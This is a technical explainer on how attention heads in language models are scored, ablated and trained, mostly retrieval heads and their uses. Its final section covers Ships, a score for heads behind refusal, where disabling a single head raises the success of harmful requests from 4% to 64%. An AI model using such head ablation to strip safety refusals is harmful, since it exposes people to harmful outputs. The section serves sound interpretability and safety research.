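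Wu and colleagues also masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on more realistic tasks. They tested extractive question answering, where the answer is in a document, using questions that GPT-4 wrote about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two results they report. Masking random heads had no significant effect.

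The next experiments used exam questions, mathematical word problems and questions that combine several facts. Masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model gave only a final answer, but it reduced performance considerably when the model reasoned step by step. In typical errors, the model missed information in the question and made up something else. Step-by-step reasoning repeatedly uses details from the question and from earlier steps, so these heads matter for short prompts as well as long documents.

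### How the test differs from prefix matching

In the prefix-matching test, the current token determines the target, whereas in the needle test the model must use the question to find the right sentence among thousands of tokens it could copy. Wu et al. and Bayram therefore treat retrieval heads as related to induction heads but distinct from them.

The two tests are harder to separate once the answer has begun. Suppose the model has written "eating a sandwich in" and the next token in the needle is "Dolores". An induction head that matches several preceding tokens would attend to "Dolores" and get credit without using the question. The question is needed mainly to start the copying, but the score gives every token equal weight. A head could therefore get most of a high retrieval score by prefix matching, so a head tagged as a retrieval head may still be an induction head.

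Bayram's simpler test avoids this problem. It records attention just before the answer begins and counts how often a head's most attended position falls anywhere in the needle. Bayram compared it with a copy score that measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle, which is closer to the original method. The heads selected by the two tests had a Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. Induction while the model writes the answer may explain part of the difference, but no one has tested this.

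The choice of test can also change the outcome of an edit. Most current models encode position by rotating queries and keys, and the dimensions that rotate slowly help distinguish long distances. Bayram set the slowest dimensions to zero in half of the tagged heads of Mistral-7B. With heads tagged by the simpler test, accuracy was only about 20 percentage points lower than when the fastest dimensions were zeroed, and the same edit to untagged heads in the same layers reduced accuracy to 58.5%. With heads tagged by the copy score, accuracy fell to zero, while editing untagged heads did no harm. This was a single run on one model, but it shows that tagging heads poorly can make an edit's effect look both weak and unspecific.

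### Near misses, paraphrases and translations

The score counts only the position that receives the most attention. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the first token and 25% on the right token in the needle gets no credit, while a head that puts only 2% on the right token gets full credit if every other position receives less. Many heads attend most to the first token, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a head retrieves nothing.

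The score also doesn't measure what a head writes, so, like prefix matching, it could pick out a copy-suppression head such as L10H7, which works against the copying.

A head gets no credit for a paraphrase, because the token it attends to must be identical to the generated one. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, a 2025 paper that instead scores heads by their attention from the question, describes this as a weakness of the original method.

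*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) measures how much the score's requirement of literal copying matters. It uses NoLiMa, a needle test in which the model must work out the answer from the needle's meaning. In the paper's example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" but writes "Yuki", the answer, so the original score gives it no credit.

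Their alternative applies direct logit attribution separately to what a head writes from each position. For a position j in the text and an answer token y, the contribution is:

φ_j = A_ij · (u_y · W_O v_j)

A_ij is the head's attention to position j, W_O v_j is what it writes from there, and u_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer token. The score is the sum of the contributions from the needle minus the amount expected from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. It is averaged over the answer's tokens, using only trials with mostly correct answers. A head with 8% of its attention on the needle can outscore one with 30%.

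To compare the scores, they disabled the top 50 heads in each ranking by replacing each head's queries with average queries. They measured the overlap between the models' answers and the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | Overlap with the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by the original score on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
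| Top 50 by the original score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Top 50 by attention to the needle, without token matching | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by contribution to the answer's logit | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402, so on this task the original score was only somewhat better than chance. Calculating the original score on NoLiMa didn't help, which suggests that the problem was the matching rule and not the choice of needles. Much of the improvement came from dropping that rule, since scoring heads by their attention to the needle already worked far better. Measuring what the heads write improved the result further in this model. But in the largest Gemma 3 model tested, disabling the heads with the most attention to the needle did more damage.

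The original score is still useful for other tasks. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, disabling the original score's top heads hurt performance more than disabling the new score's top heads in both Gemma 3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the new score's top heads hurt more, reducing accuracy from 55% to 8%.

Translation creates a similar problem. Patel and colleagues placed English needles in English texts but had the models answer in another language. They used a second language model to match each token of the answer to its English counterpart, and credited a head for attending to that counterpart. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 heads by this measure and the top 15 by the original score had only two heads in common for German and none for Afrikaans.

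They then masked the top 25 heads by each measure and tested the models entirely within one language, on exam questions that require reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy over five languages was 29.3% with no heads masked and 25.5% with random heads masked. It fell to 12.1% without the ordinary retrieval heads and to 8.6% without the translating ones, although in Chinese, masking the ordinary retrieval heads lowered accuracy more. The translating heads thus matter even when the task involves no translation. However, when the researchers checked the matches used to score these heads against human judgements, about a third were wrong.

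### Heads that copy at only some steps

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) challenged the assumption behind a fixed list of retrieval heads, that the same heads retrieve information throughout an answer. It scored heads separately at every step, giving a head 1 if it met the two copying conditions for the token being generated and 0 if it didn't. The needles contained long random strings, so the models couldn't have seen them in training.

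They compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the top 20 by average score. Like Bayram, they measured the overlap using Jaccard similarity. The table's last two columns are rough estimates calculated from their published averages.

| Model | Heads in the model | Average active per step | Active at least once | Jaccard similarity to top 20 | Active heads in top 20 | Active heads in top 100 |
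|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.35 | 66% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.31 | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.46 | 63% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.21 | 73% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.18 | 66% | 99% |

The set of active heads changes quickly, with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.28 to 0.51 between consecutive tokens. Over many answers, Llama-3.1-8B used 238 of its heads at least once, almost a quarter of the total.

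The similarity falls further when the fixed list grows to 50 or 100 heads. Lin and colleagues conclude that even a longer list would miss most of the active heads, but the similarity would fall even if the list included all of them. If 13 heads are active and all are on a list of 100, the similarity is only 13/100, or 0.13. The measured value for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.124, so nearly all of the active heads must have been on the list. A list of 20, by contrast, misses about a third of them at a typical step. The evidence therefore fits a changing set of active heads drawn almost entirely from a fairly stable pool of about 100.

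The researchers let Llama-3.1-8B process each step normally, identified the active heads, then masked those heads and had the model generate the token again. Accuracy was close to zero for most text lengths and needle positions. Masking the same number of heads from the fixed list, or random heads, reduced accuracy far less. When they masked up to 20 active heads at a time, other heads began to copy in their place, including about five to seven from the fixed list, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero.

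This comparison favours the changing set because it contains the heads that attend to the right token at each step and, over a whole answer, affects many more heads than the fixed set does. Bayram's result for OLMo-2-7B suggests that a fixed set can be just as damaging if it is large enough. Anyone who wants to disable retrieval permanently should therefore tag more than the top 20 heads, but the heads active at a given step are a better target for changing a single answer.

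Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis on HotpotQA, where models must combine several facts to answer a question. Token matching doesn't suit this task, so they measured the share of a head's attention that goes to the relevant facts, excluding the first and most recent tokens. The important heads again changed from step to step, and masking them hurt performance more than masking a fixed set.

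They also used five heads at a time to choose which passages the model could see. In Llama-3.1-8B, predicting the best heads at each step gave an F1 score of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for a fixed set. With ten or twenty heads, the advantage shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed set did better (0.539 against 0.499).

### Effects of training and head width

The heads in use change within an answer, but their average ranking is fairly stable in later training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed Tencent's 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly from long documents. The number of retrieval heads and their average score both rose. Of the top 30 heads at the start, 24 were still in the top 30 after 20 billion tokens. Between later checkpoints, 28 or 29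 stayed in the top 30.

The average retrieval score also correlated with results on three long-text benchmarks, at 0.62 to 0.90. The researchers suggest using it to monitor training with little compute. But the correlations come from only six checkpoints of one model, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. The weakest correlation wasn't statistically significant.

The length of the texts used in fine-tuning can also affect the scores. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same version of Llama-3-8B separately on UltraChat, whose conversations average 568 tokens, and ChatQA2, whose examples average 9,548. The scores of all heads added up to 15.39 after training on UltraChat and 16.94 after ChatQA2, a difference of about 10%. Among heads that passed the 0.1 cut-off, 35 scored higher after the long examples and 11 after the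 short ones. Largely the same heads were active in both models.

A mixture with 10% short examples gave the highest total, 17.31, so longer examples aren't always better. The haystacks in this study had at most 512 tokens, so the scores don't measure retrieval from long texts. The two datasets differ in content as well as length. ChatQA2 is designed to train models to answer from supplied documents, which alone could strengthen copying.

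Swapping attention weights between the two models gave some evidence that the change matters. On mathematical word problems, the model trained on short examples improved from 54.7% to 67.8% when it received the other model's attention weights. The reverse swap lowered the other model's accuracy from 68.8% to 65.2%. But these swaps replaced every head, so they don't show that the retrieval heads were responsible.

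The share of heads that pass depends on head width, the number of dimensions in a head's queries, keys and values. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models from scratch with either many narrow heads or a few wide ones, keeping the total number of parameters the same. Only one layer in four could attend to the whole text, so they scored only the heads in those layers. The table gives averages over three runs of their 0.6-billion-parameter models. The last column is the average score out of 100 on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks.

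| Head width | Heads scored | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

Results varied a lot between runs, but a single set of 3-billion-parameter models followed the same order, with RULER scores of 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9. Wider heads improved retrieval without increasing the number of retrieval heads, so counting these heads is a poor way to compare models with different architectures.

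Tokui and colleagues also repeated the long-text stage of training with all the query, key, value and output matrices frozen. The models ended up with almost as many retrieval heads as after full training, and mostly the same ones. In models with a width of 128, the average number rose from 4 to 7 with or without freezing. A head can thus cross the cut-off without any change to its own matrices, because other parts of the model have changed what it reads.

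Rules that select a fixed percentage of heads don't work across model widths either. The top 5% would be about five heads in the narrowest of these small models and only one in the widest, although six or seven heads pass the cut-off in each.

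## Retrieval scores based on the question, and edits guided by retrieval tags

The copy-and-paste score tests heads only while the model generates its answer, but a head may attend to the right passage earlier, while the model processes the question. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues instead score each head by how much attention it directs from the question's tokens to the relevant passages. They call the top-scoring heads query-focused retrieval heads, or QRHeads.

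### The query-focused score

The prompt contains a set of passages followed by a question. The question has to come last because tokens can attend only to earlier positions. For a question q and its relevant passages D*, a head's score is:

QRscore(q) = (1/|q|) · Σ_i Σ_j A_ij, summed over every token i in q and every token j in D*

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question and A_ij is the head's attention from token i to token j. Suppose a question has four tokens, which give the relevant passage 0.30, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15 of their attention. The head's score for this question is 0.80/4, or 0.20. Its final score is the average over many questions.

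To compute this score, the researcher needs to know which passages are relevant, but doesn't need a reference answer or any model output. A head can still get a score above zero if it attends mostly to the first token, or if it finds a passage that the model will paraphrase. Like the copy-and-paste score, this score doesn't measure what the head writes.

A head can score high without distinguishing relevant passages from irrelevant ones. For example, in a prompt with five passages, only one of them relevant, one head might give each passage 0.20 of its attention, while another gives 0.90 to the first token of the prompt and 0.10 to the relevant passage. The first head scores twice as high, although only the second identifies the right passage. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) introduces a score that also penalises attention to irrelevant passages,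 which would favour the second head.

### Data and overlap with copy-and-paste heads

Zhang, Yin and colleagues needed few examples to score heads. They used 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark and, for search tasks, 128 real search queries from Natural Questions. To check whether the choice of examples mattered, they scored heads on three separate sets of 128 search questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, any two of the resulting top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads. Heads found on texts of 32,000 tokens also worked on texts of 128,000 tokens, although heads found on the longer texts usually did better there.

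The overlap with the older tag is much smaller. In the same model, the top 32 heads by each score had 8 in common, and the top 64 had 32 in common. Random selections of these sizes from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 1 and 4 heads, so the scores are related but select largely different heads near the top.

Masking the top 32 QRHeads made Llama-3.1-8B fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copy-and-paste heads did much less damage, even though they were identified using the needle test itself and the QRHeads were identified using chat histories. This may be because QRHeads locate the needle before the answer begins, whereas some copy-and-paste heads only continue a copy already under way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between masking the two sets was clear with 16 heads but smaller with 32.

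### Finding relevant passages

The first use of QRHeads is to rank passages, which leaves the model unchanged. Zhang, Yin and colleagues average the attention each passage receives from the question across 16 heads. They then subtract the attention it receives when "N/A" replaces the question, which corrects for passages that attract attention regardless of the question. As *Re³Rank* (2026) explains, this kind of ranker takes its scores directly from attention, so the model doesn't have to write out a ranking.

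The experiments compared four choices of heads on LongMemEval and BEIR, a group of search tasks. The LongMemEval figures are the percentage of relevant passages the method found, and the BEIR figures are scores from 0 to 100 for the top ten results.

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
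| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 copy-and-paste heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 QRHeads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

The new method changes both the formula and the examples, so the researchers also applied the new formula to the old needle data. On BEIR, this raised Llama's result from 43.4 to 46.8, compared with 47.5 for the full method. The formula also accounted for most of the improvement in both of Qwen's results. On LongMemEval, however, it raised Llama's result only from 81.5 to 83.4, and the more realistic examples contributed slightly more than the formula did.

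Better rankings don't always produce much better answers. With five passages from LongMemEval, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 59.5% when QRHeads ranked the passages and 58.4% when an earlier method ranked them using all heads. Reading only the top-ranked passages instead of the whole text improved the model's accuracy by more than 10% on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, which asks models to verify claims about books, so most of the gain on LongMemEval didn't depend on selecting heads. Selection mattered far more in Llama-3.1-70B, where accuracy on LongMemEval was 64.2% with QRHeads and 43.0% with all heads.

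Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, trained Qwen3-4B to rank passages through 16 selected QRHeads. Their loss rewards more attention from these heads to relevant passages than to irrelevant ones. Training updated the whole model, not just the selected heads. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of relevant passages in the top five rose from 58.1% to 63.6%. A conventional ranking model of the same size reached 59.4% after training on the same data.

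Li and colleagues also report that the results depend little on which heads are chosen, and that training heads from the middle layers works just as well. The retrieval tag therefore seems to matter less once training can change where heads attend.

### Training against answers from a masked model

RetMask uses copy-and-paste heads to create training data. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki describe the method, which has four steps:

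1. Tag heads with the needle test. The cut-off was 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave 40 heads, and 0.05 for the other models, which gave 79 heads in Qwen3-8B.
2. Make a copy of the model and set the output weights of the tagged heads to zero.
3. Have the original and the masked copy answer the same prompts, about 294,000 of them for Llama, taken from ordinary chat conversations.
4. Train the original model to prefer its own answers to those of the masked copy, using direct preference optimisation. This method raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

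The masked copy tends to omit details. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, it shortened the name to "Chengdu" and left out part of the address. The masking is used only to produce bad answers, so the final model keeps all its heads.

The controls used the same procedure but masked an equal number of random heads without the retrieval tag. The table gives average scores out of 100 on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, at the longest text length tested for each model.

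| Model and text length | Before training | After masking untagged heads | After masking retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128K tokens | 46.40 | 47.19 | 48.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128K tokens | 44.73 | 45.48 | 45.62 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 64K tokens | 25.00 | 23.18 | 25.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, 64K tokens | 35.07 | 34.34 | 35.54 |

In Llama, masking untagged heads produced about a third of the gain. Using a smaller model's answers as the rejected ones produced about half. The rest appears to depend on the retrieval tag, and it recurred when Ma and Okazaki used different conversations. The largest proportional improvements were in citing sources (from 3.09 to 5.25) and re-ranking passages (from 13.73 to 18.16), whereas masking untagged heads lowered the re-ranking score to 11.38. On synthetic recall tasks, which are closest to the needle test, masking untagged heads did better than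 masking retrieval heads.

The Qwen3-8B result gives little support to the retrieval tag. RetMask averaged 45.62, while the average for another control, which masked heads chosen at random from the whole model, is listed as 45.86 in one table and 45.37 in another. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The choice of cut-off adds to the uncertainty. Ma and Okazaki tried 0.05 and 0.1 on a version of HELMET that takes less compute, and kept the better cut-off for each model. Qwen's gain on this version was 1.20 points at 0.05 but only 0.16 at 0.1, and at 0.1 Olmo-3-7B-Think did worse than before training. They chose the cut-off on the same benchmark they used for the final results, so the smaller gains may be slightly inflated.

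The paper attributes the differences between models to how retrieval is distributed across heads. When retrieval is concentrated in a few heads, as in Llama, masking them makes the rejected answers much worse and gives the training a clear signal. When many heads contribute, the remaining heads compensate for the masked ones. This explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it.

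RetMask also changed the tagged heads, although the training could update any part of the model. In Llama, the retrieval scores of the masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. Ma and Okazaki don't report these changes for the controls, so some of the increase might occur whichever heads are masked. They also didn't try masking QRHeads.

### Strengthening parts of the context during generation

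DySCO uses QRHeads while the model generates text. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *DYSCO* after studying a route-finding task, in which the model reads a long list of one-way connections between cities and has to follow them from one city to another. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. Yet at most steps, its QRHeads still ranked the right connection in the top 5% by attention, although the amount of attention it received had fallen sharply.

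At each new token, DySCO makes three changes to ordinary generation:

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers, averages the attention of the QRHeads and blends the result with the average from earlier steps.
2. It selects the tokens that receive the most attention, until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total or reach a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the whole model with extra attention to the selected tokens in every head.

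DySCO increases attention to the selected tokens by adding log β to each one's attention logit before softmax, which multiplies its weight by β before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a head gives the selected tokens 20% of its attention and β is 2. Their weight doubles to 0.4 while the other tokens keep 0.8, so the selected tokens' new share is 0.4/1.2, or 33%. A head that gives the selected tokens almost no attention will still give them little after this change.

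With texts of up to 128,000 tokens, DySCO improved Qwen3-8B by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER. The model also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, where it must find one conversation in a list of similar ones, but MRCR had been used to choose DySCO's settings. DySCO raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 46% to 52%. It doesn't change the model's weights, but its extra partial run at every token made generation about 1.7 times slower.

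For comparison, Ye and colleagues used 16 random heads to select the tokens in Qwen3-8B. They also tried selecting the tokens once at the start and keeping them for the whole answer.

| Method | LongBench v2, 64K tokens | Route finding, 16K tokens | Multiple-choice questions on long texts, 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO with QRHeads | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
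| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Tokens selected once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

On route finding, nearly all of the gain depends on the tag. On the other two tasks, random heads produced a little under half of the gain, probably because many heads attend to relevant text to some extent. Ye and colleagues didn't try copy-and-paste heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether QRHeads are better than heads tagged with the older score. The QRHeads only select the tokens, and the edit itself affects attention in every head.

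Performance falls when the selection stays fixed, which fits the earlier finding that the active retrieval heads change from token to token. Here, however, the set of heads is constant and only the text they point to changes, so a fixed tag can be useful even when the model needs different information at each step.

### Choosing heads that need the whole text

Other researchers use a retrieval tag to decide which heads to leave unchanged. When a model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes about 137 gigabytes of memory for a million tokens in Llama-3-8B. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang et al., 2024) reduces this by storing the keys and values of all tokens only for heads tagged as retrieval heads. The other heads, called streaming heads, keep only those of the first and most recent tokens.

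Their definition of a retrieval head follows from this purpose. A retrieval head is one whose restriction to the first and most recent tokens significantly changes the model's output. To find such heads, they give each head a gate α between 0 and 1 and mix two versions of its output:

output = α · (attention to the whole text) + (1 − α) · (attention to the first and most recent tokens)

All gates start at 1. The researchers freeze the model's weights and adjust only the gates, on long texts that contain ten random passages of 32 words for the model to recall. The loss has two parts:

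loss = (change in the model's final-layer vectors) + 0.05 · Σ|α|

The first part keeps a gate high if closing it would change how the model recalls the passages, while the second part pushes every gate towards 0. After 2,000 steps, heads with gates above a chosen cut-off keep the whole text. In Llama 3 models, several heads share keys and values, so each gate controls a whole group.

This procedure tests the same change that Xiao and colleagues later make to the model. They argue that scores based on attention can miss important heads because such scores ignore the value vectors and the effect on the final output. They report that their selection allows more compression than selecting heads by attention patterns, which suggests that the gain depends on how the heads were chosen. In a preliminary test, restricting retrieval heads to the first and most recent tokens severely reduced the model's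 ability to recall a hidden passage, while restricting streaming heads the same way had little effect.

Llama-2-7B performed about as well on the needle test when a quarter of its heads kept the whole text as when all of them did. Llama-3-8B needed half of its heads to keep it. These shares are far larger than the 3% to 6% of heads that pass the copy-and-paste cut-off, partly because the user decides how many heads to keep. A head may also need distant text for a purpose other than copying, so the two tags aren't interchangeable despite sharing a name.

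### Localization heads in a vision-language model

A similar score can identify heads that find details in images. Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and process them along with the text. A high-resolution photograph may become about 8,100 tokens, of which a small object covers only a few. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, looked for heads that attend to the right ones in Qwen3.5-4B. They scored the 128 heads that can attend to every image token, using 96 questions for which they knew where in the image the answer was:

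score = log(p_G + ε) − log(p_C + ε)

Here p_G is the share of the head's attention to the image that falls on the relevant region, p_C is the average share that falls on two other regions of the same size, and ε is a constant. A head that attends equally to all parts of the image scores 0. Unlike the query-focused score, this one doesn't reward a head for attending to everything or penalise it for attending mostly to text. The ranking was fairly stable, since six of the top eight heads were the same when the score was recalculated on questions from a different benchmark.

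Setting the outputs of the top four heads to zero lowered the model's accuracy on 1,396 questions about small details from 74.1% to 60.3%. Zeroing four random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 73.5%, which is 13.2 points higher than with the top four zeroed (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 15.5). This gap was 14.1, 15.0 and 9.1 points on the three benchmarks that supplied the questions.

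Some of this damage may come from answers that the model never finished. It reasons at length before answering, and it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens on 327 questions without the tagged heads, compared with 24 when random heads were removed instead. In a test on 95 questions without this reasoning, removing eight tagged heads reduced accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while removing random heads from the same layers did not change it. The tagged heads therefore affect the answer itself as well as whether the model finishes reasoning.

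Removing the heads hurt performance much more than amplifying their attention to the image helped. Extra attention doesn't help if it goes to the wrong part of the image, and the researchers increased the top four heads' attention to the whole image as the reasoning grew longer. Accuracy stayed between 73.9% and 74.2% at every strength they tried.

Wang, Wu and Wang therefore trained the top ten heads to attend to the right region. They added a loss that compares each head's attention to the relevant object with its attention to an equal area of background. They applied it at output tokens that give a fact about the image, such as the colour of a kite, because the heads attend clearly more to the relevant region there but not at the final answer. In the first stage of training, the extra loss changed only the query weights of these ten heads, while the ordinary loss updated all the attention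 weights in the three layers containing them.

After this stage, the model scored 76.1%, compared with 74.7% after the same training without the extra loss. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, the two versions differed by 1.8 points (interval 0.5 to 2.9). Keeping the extra loss during reinforcement learning gave the best result, 76.6%. This was 0.9 points above a control that dropped the loss at that stage, but the interval was −0.5 to 2.2, so the additional benefit is uncertain.

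These controls isolate the effect of the extra loss but not that of the choice of heads. The researchers didn't apply the same loss to ten random heads, which might also have learned to attend to the right region. They compared their method with one that trains the average attention of a whole layer, which reached 73.6%, but that method also uses a different loss at different tokens. The ablation shows that the model relies on the tagged heads, but there is no equivalent evidence that they are the best ones to train.

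## Ablation scores for heads that affect refusal

Zhou and colleagues score heads that affect refusal by ablation, disabling one head at a time and measuring how much the model's response to a harmful request changes. They use ablation because the scores for induction and retrieval heads measure whether a head attends to a token that should come next in the output, and a harmful request usually contains no such token. The model may begin its refusal with "I cannot", "Sorry" or "As an AI", for example. Whether a request is harmful can also depend on several words together, so researchers can't say in advance where a head should attend.

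The most direct way to measure a head's effect on refusal would be to ablate it, generate full answers and check whether the model still refuses. Llama-2-7b-chat, the main model that Zhou and colleagues study, has 1,024 heads, and each would need its own answers to every request in the test set. Based on partial runs, they estimate that this would take about 850 hours, or five weeks, on one A100 graphics processor with answers of up to 128 tokens. Their own score takes 6 hours because it doesn't require the model to write an answer.

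### The score for a single request

The Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares the model's predictions with and without one head:

1. Run the intact model on a harmful request and record the probability of every possible next token.
2. Ablate one head and run the model on the same request again.
3. Calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

In symbols, for a request q and a head h:

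Ships(q, h) = Σ_t p(t) · ln(p(t) / p_h(t))

Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model and p_h(t) is its probability with the head ablated. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, refuse and comply, and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the scores of two heads with opposite effects.

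| Refuse and comply after ablation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) | 0.226 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01) | 0.144 |

Ablating the first head makes the model four times as likely to comply. Ablating the second makes it refuse even more reliably, yet the second head's score is more than half the first's. KL divergence is never negative, so the score measures the size of a change but not its direction.

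Zhou and colleagues assume that any departure from a safety-trained model's usual predictions is a shift towards complying, because such a model refuses harmful requests in much the same way each time. This assumption is more reasonable when the intact model almost always refuses. If its probability of refusing starts at 0.999, a fall to 0.6 scores 0.503, while a rise to 0.9999 scores only 0.0014. Llama-2-7b-chat answered about 4% of the harmful requests before any ablation. Vicuna-7b-v1.5, the other model they tested, answered 27%, so heads that reduce refusal could more easily be mistaken for heads that support it.

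A head can also score high when ablating it changes only the wording of refusals. Suppose the intact model begins with "Sorry" 45% of the time, "I cannot" 45% of the time and a compliant answer 10% of the time. If ablating a head changes these figures to 85%, 5% and 10%, the model refuses as often as before, but the head scores 0.703. That is about three times the score of the head whose ablation raised compliance from 10% to 40%.

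A logit gap would preserve the direction of the change, but computing it would require choosing which tokens count as refusing and which as complying, and many different tokens can begin either kind of answer.

A later paper describes a version of Ships that does have a direction. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, which finds safety-related components by training on/off masks, give this formula:

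Ships(h) = average over harmful requests of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal with h removed))

The two heads in the table would score 0.3 and 0 by this formula. It is closer to what most readers would expect a safety score to measure, but it isn't the one Zhou and colleagues define. It is also biased, because it counts only decreases in the probability of refusal. A head that raises that probability by 0.1 on half of the requests and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half has no net effect but scores 0.05. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable, so anyone who reports a Ships value should state which formula they used.

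### Attack success with one head ablated

Zhou and colleagues tested whether high-scoring heads affect actual refusals by ablating the top-scoring head for each request and generating an answer. They used harmful requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered.

With uniform-attention ablation, the average attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64 for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 for Vicuna. The figure of 0.064 for Llama in the paper's introduction is a misprint. The text describing the experiment gives 0.64, and an appendix table lists rates of 0.59, 0.65 and 0.67 for the three collections, which also average 0.64.

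The judge is a simple program that counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of about 40 words and phrases associated with refusal, including common expressions such as "However", "In fact" and "responsible". A harmful answer that includes one of these would therefore count as safe, while a useless or irrelevant answer could count as a successful attack if it contained nothing on the list. Zhou and colleagues extended the list after reading outputs from the ablated models, because ablation had changed the models' style. They also programmed the judge to treat very repetitive answers, and those under 32 tokens, as harmless.

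The prompt format also matters. Zhou and colleagues left out system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a conversation, because these can cause a refusal by themselves. They showed this with two base models, which had received no safety training but refused nearly all harmful requests when given written instructions and a few example answers. A score computed with a system prompt could therefore pick out heads that help the model follow instructions in general.

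With Llama's official format and default system prompt restored, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, but ablation still raised the attack success rate, to above 0.3. With a longer prompt that explicitly prohibited harmful answers, the ablated model sometimes repeated part of the prompt instead of refusing or answering.

Ships measures only the model's first prediction, but a model can also begin to comply and then refuse ("However, I can't help with that"). To test this, Zhou and colleagues had Llama continue answers that already began by agreeing. The intact model failed to switch to refusing in 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the collection. With uniform-attention ablation, the failure rate was 68% to 76%, so the effect isn't limited to the first few words.

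### The score for a set of requests

A head that matters for one request may not matter for another. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed a second version of Ships, which gives each head one score for a whole collection. It compares the model's internal representations instead of its predictions:

1. Run the intact model on every harmful request and save its final-layer activations.
2. Stack these vectors into a matrix M and apply singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. This splits the matrix into separate patterns and ranks them by how much of the matrix they account for.
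3. Keep the first few columns of U, which hold the strongest patterns.
4. Repeat the process with one head ablated.
5. Measure the angles between the two sets of columns.

Each set of columns spans a subspace, which is a flat region such as a line or a plane. Principal angles measure how far one subspace is tilted relative to another. If σ_r is the r-th singular value of the product of the two sets of columns, U_intactᵀ U_ablated, the score is:

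Ships(Q, h) = Σ_r arccos(σ_r)

For example, suppose the researchers keep two columns and the singular values are 1 and 0.5. The corresponding angles are 0° and 60°, so the score is 60°, or 1.05 radians. Identical subspaces have a score of 0.

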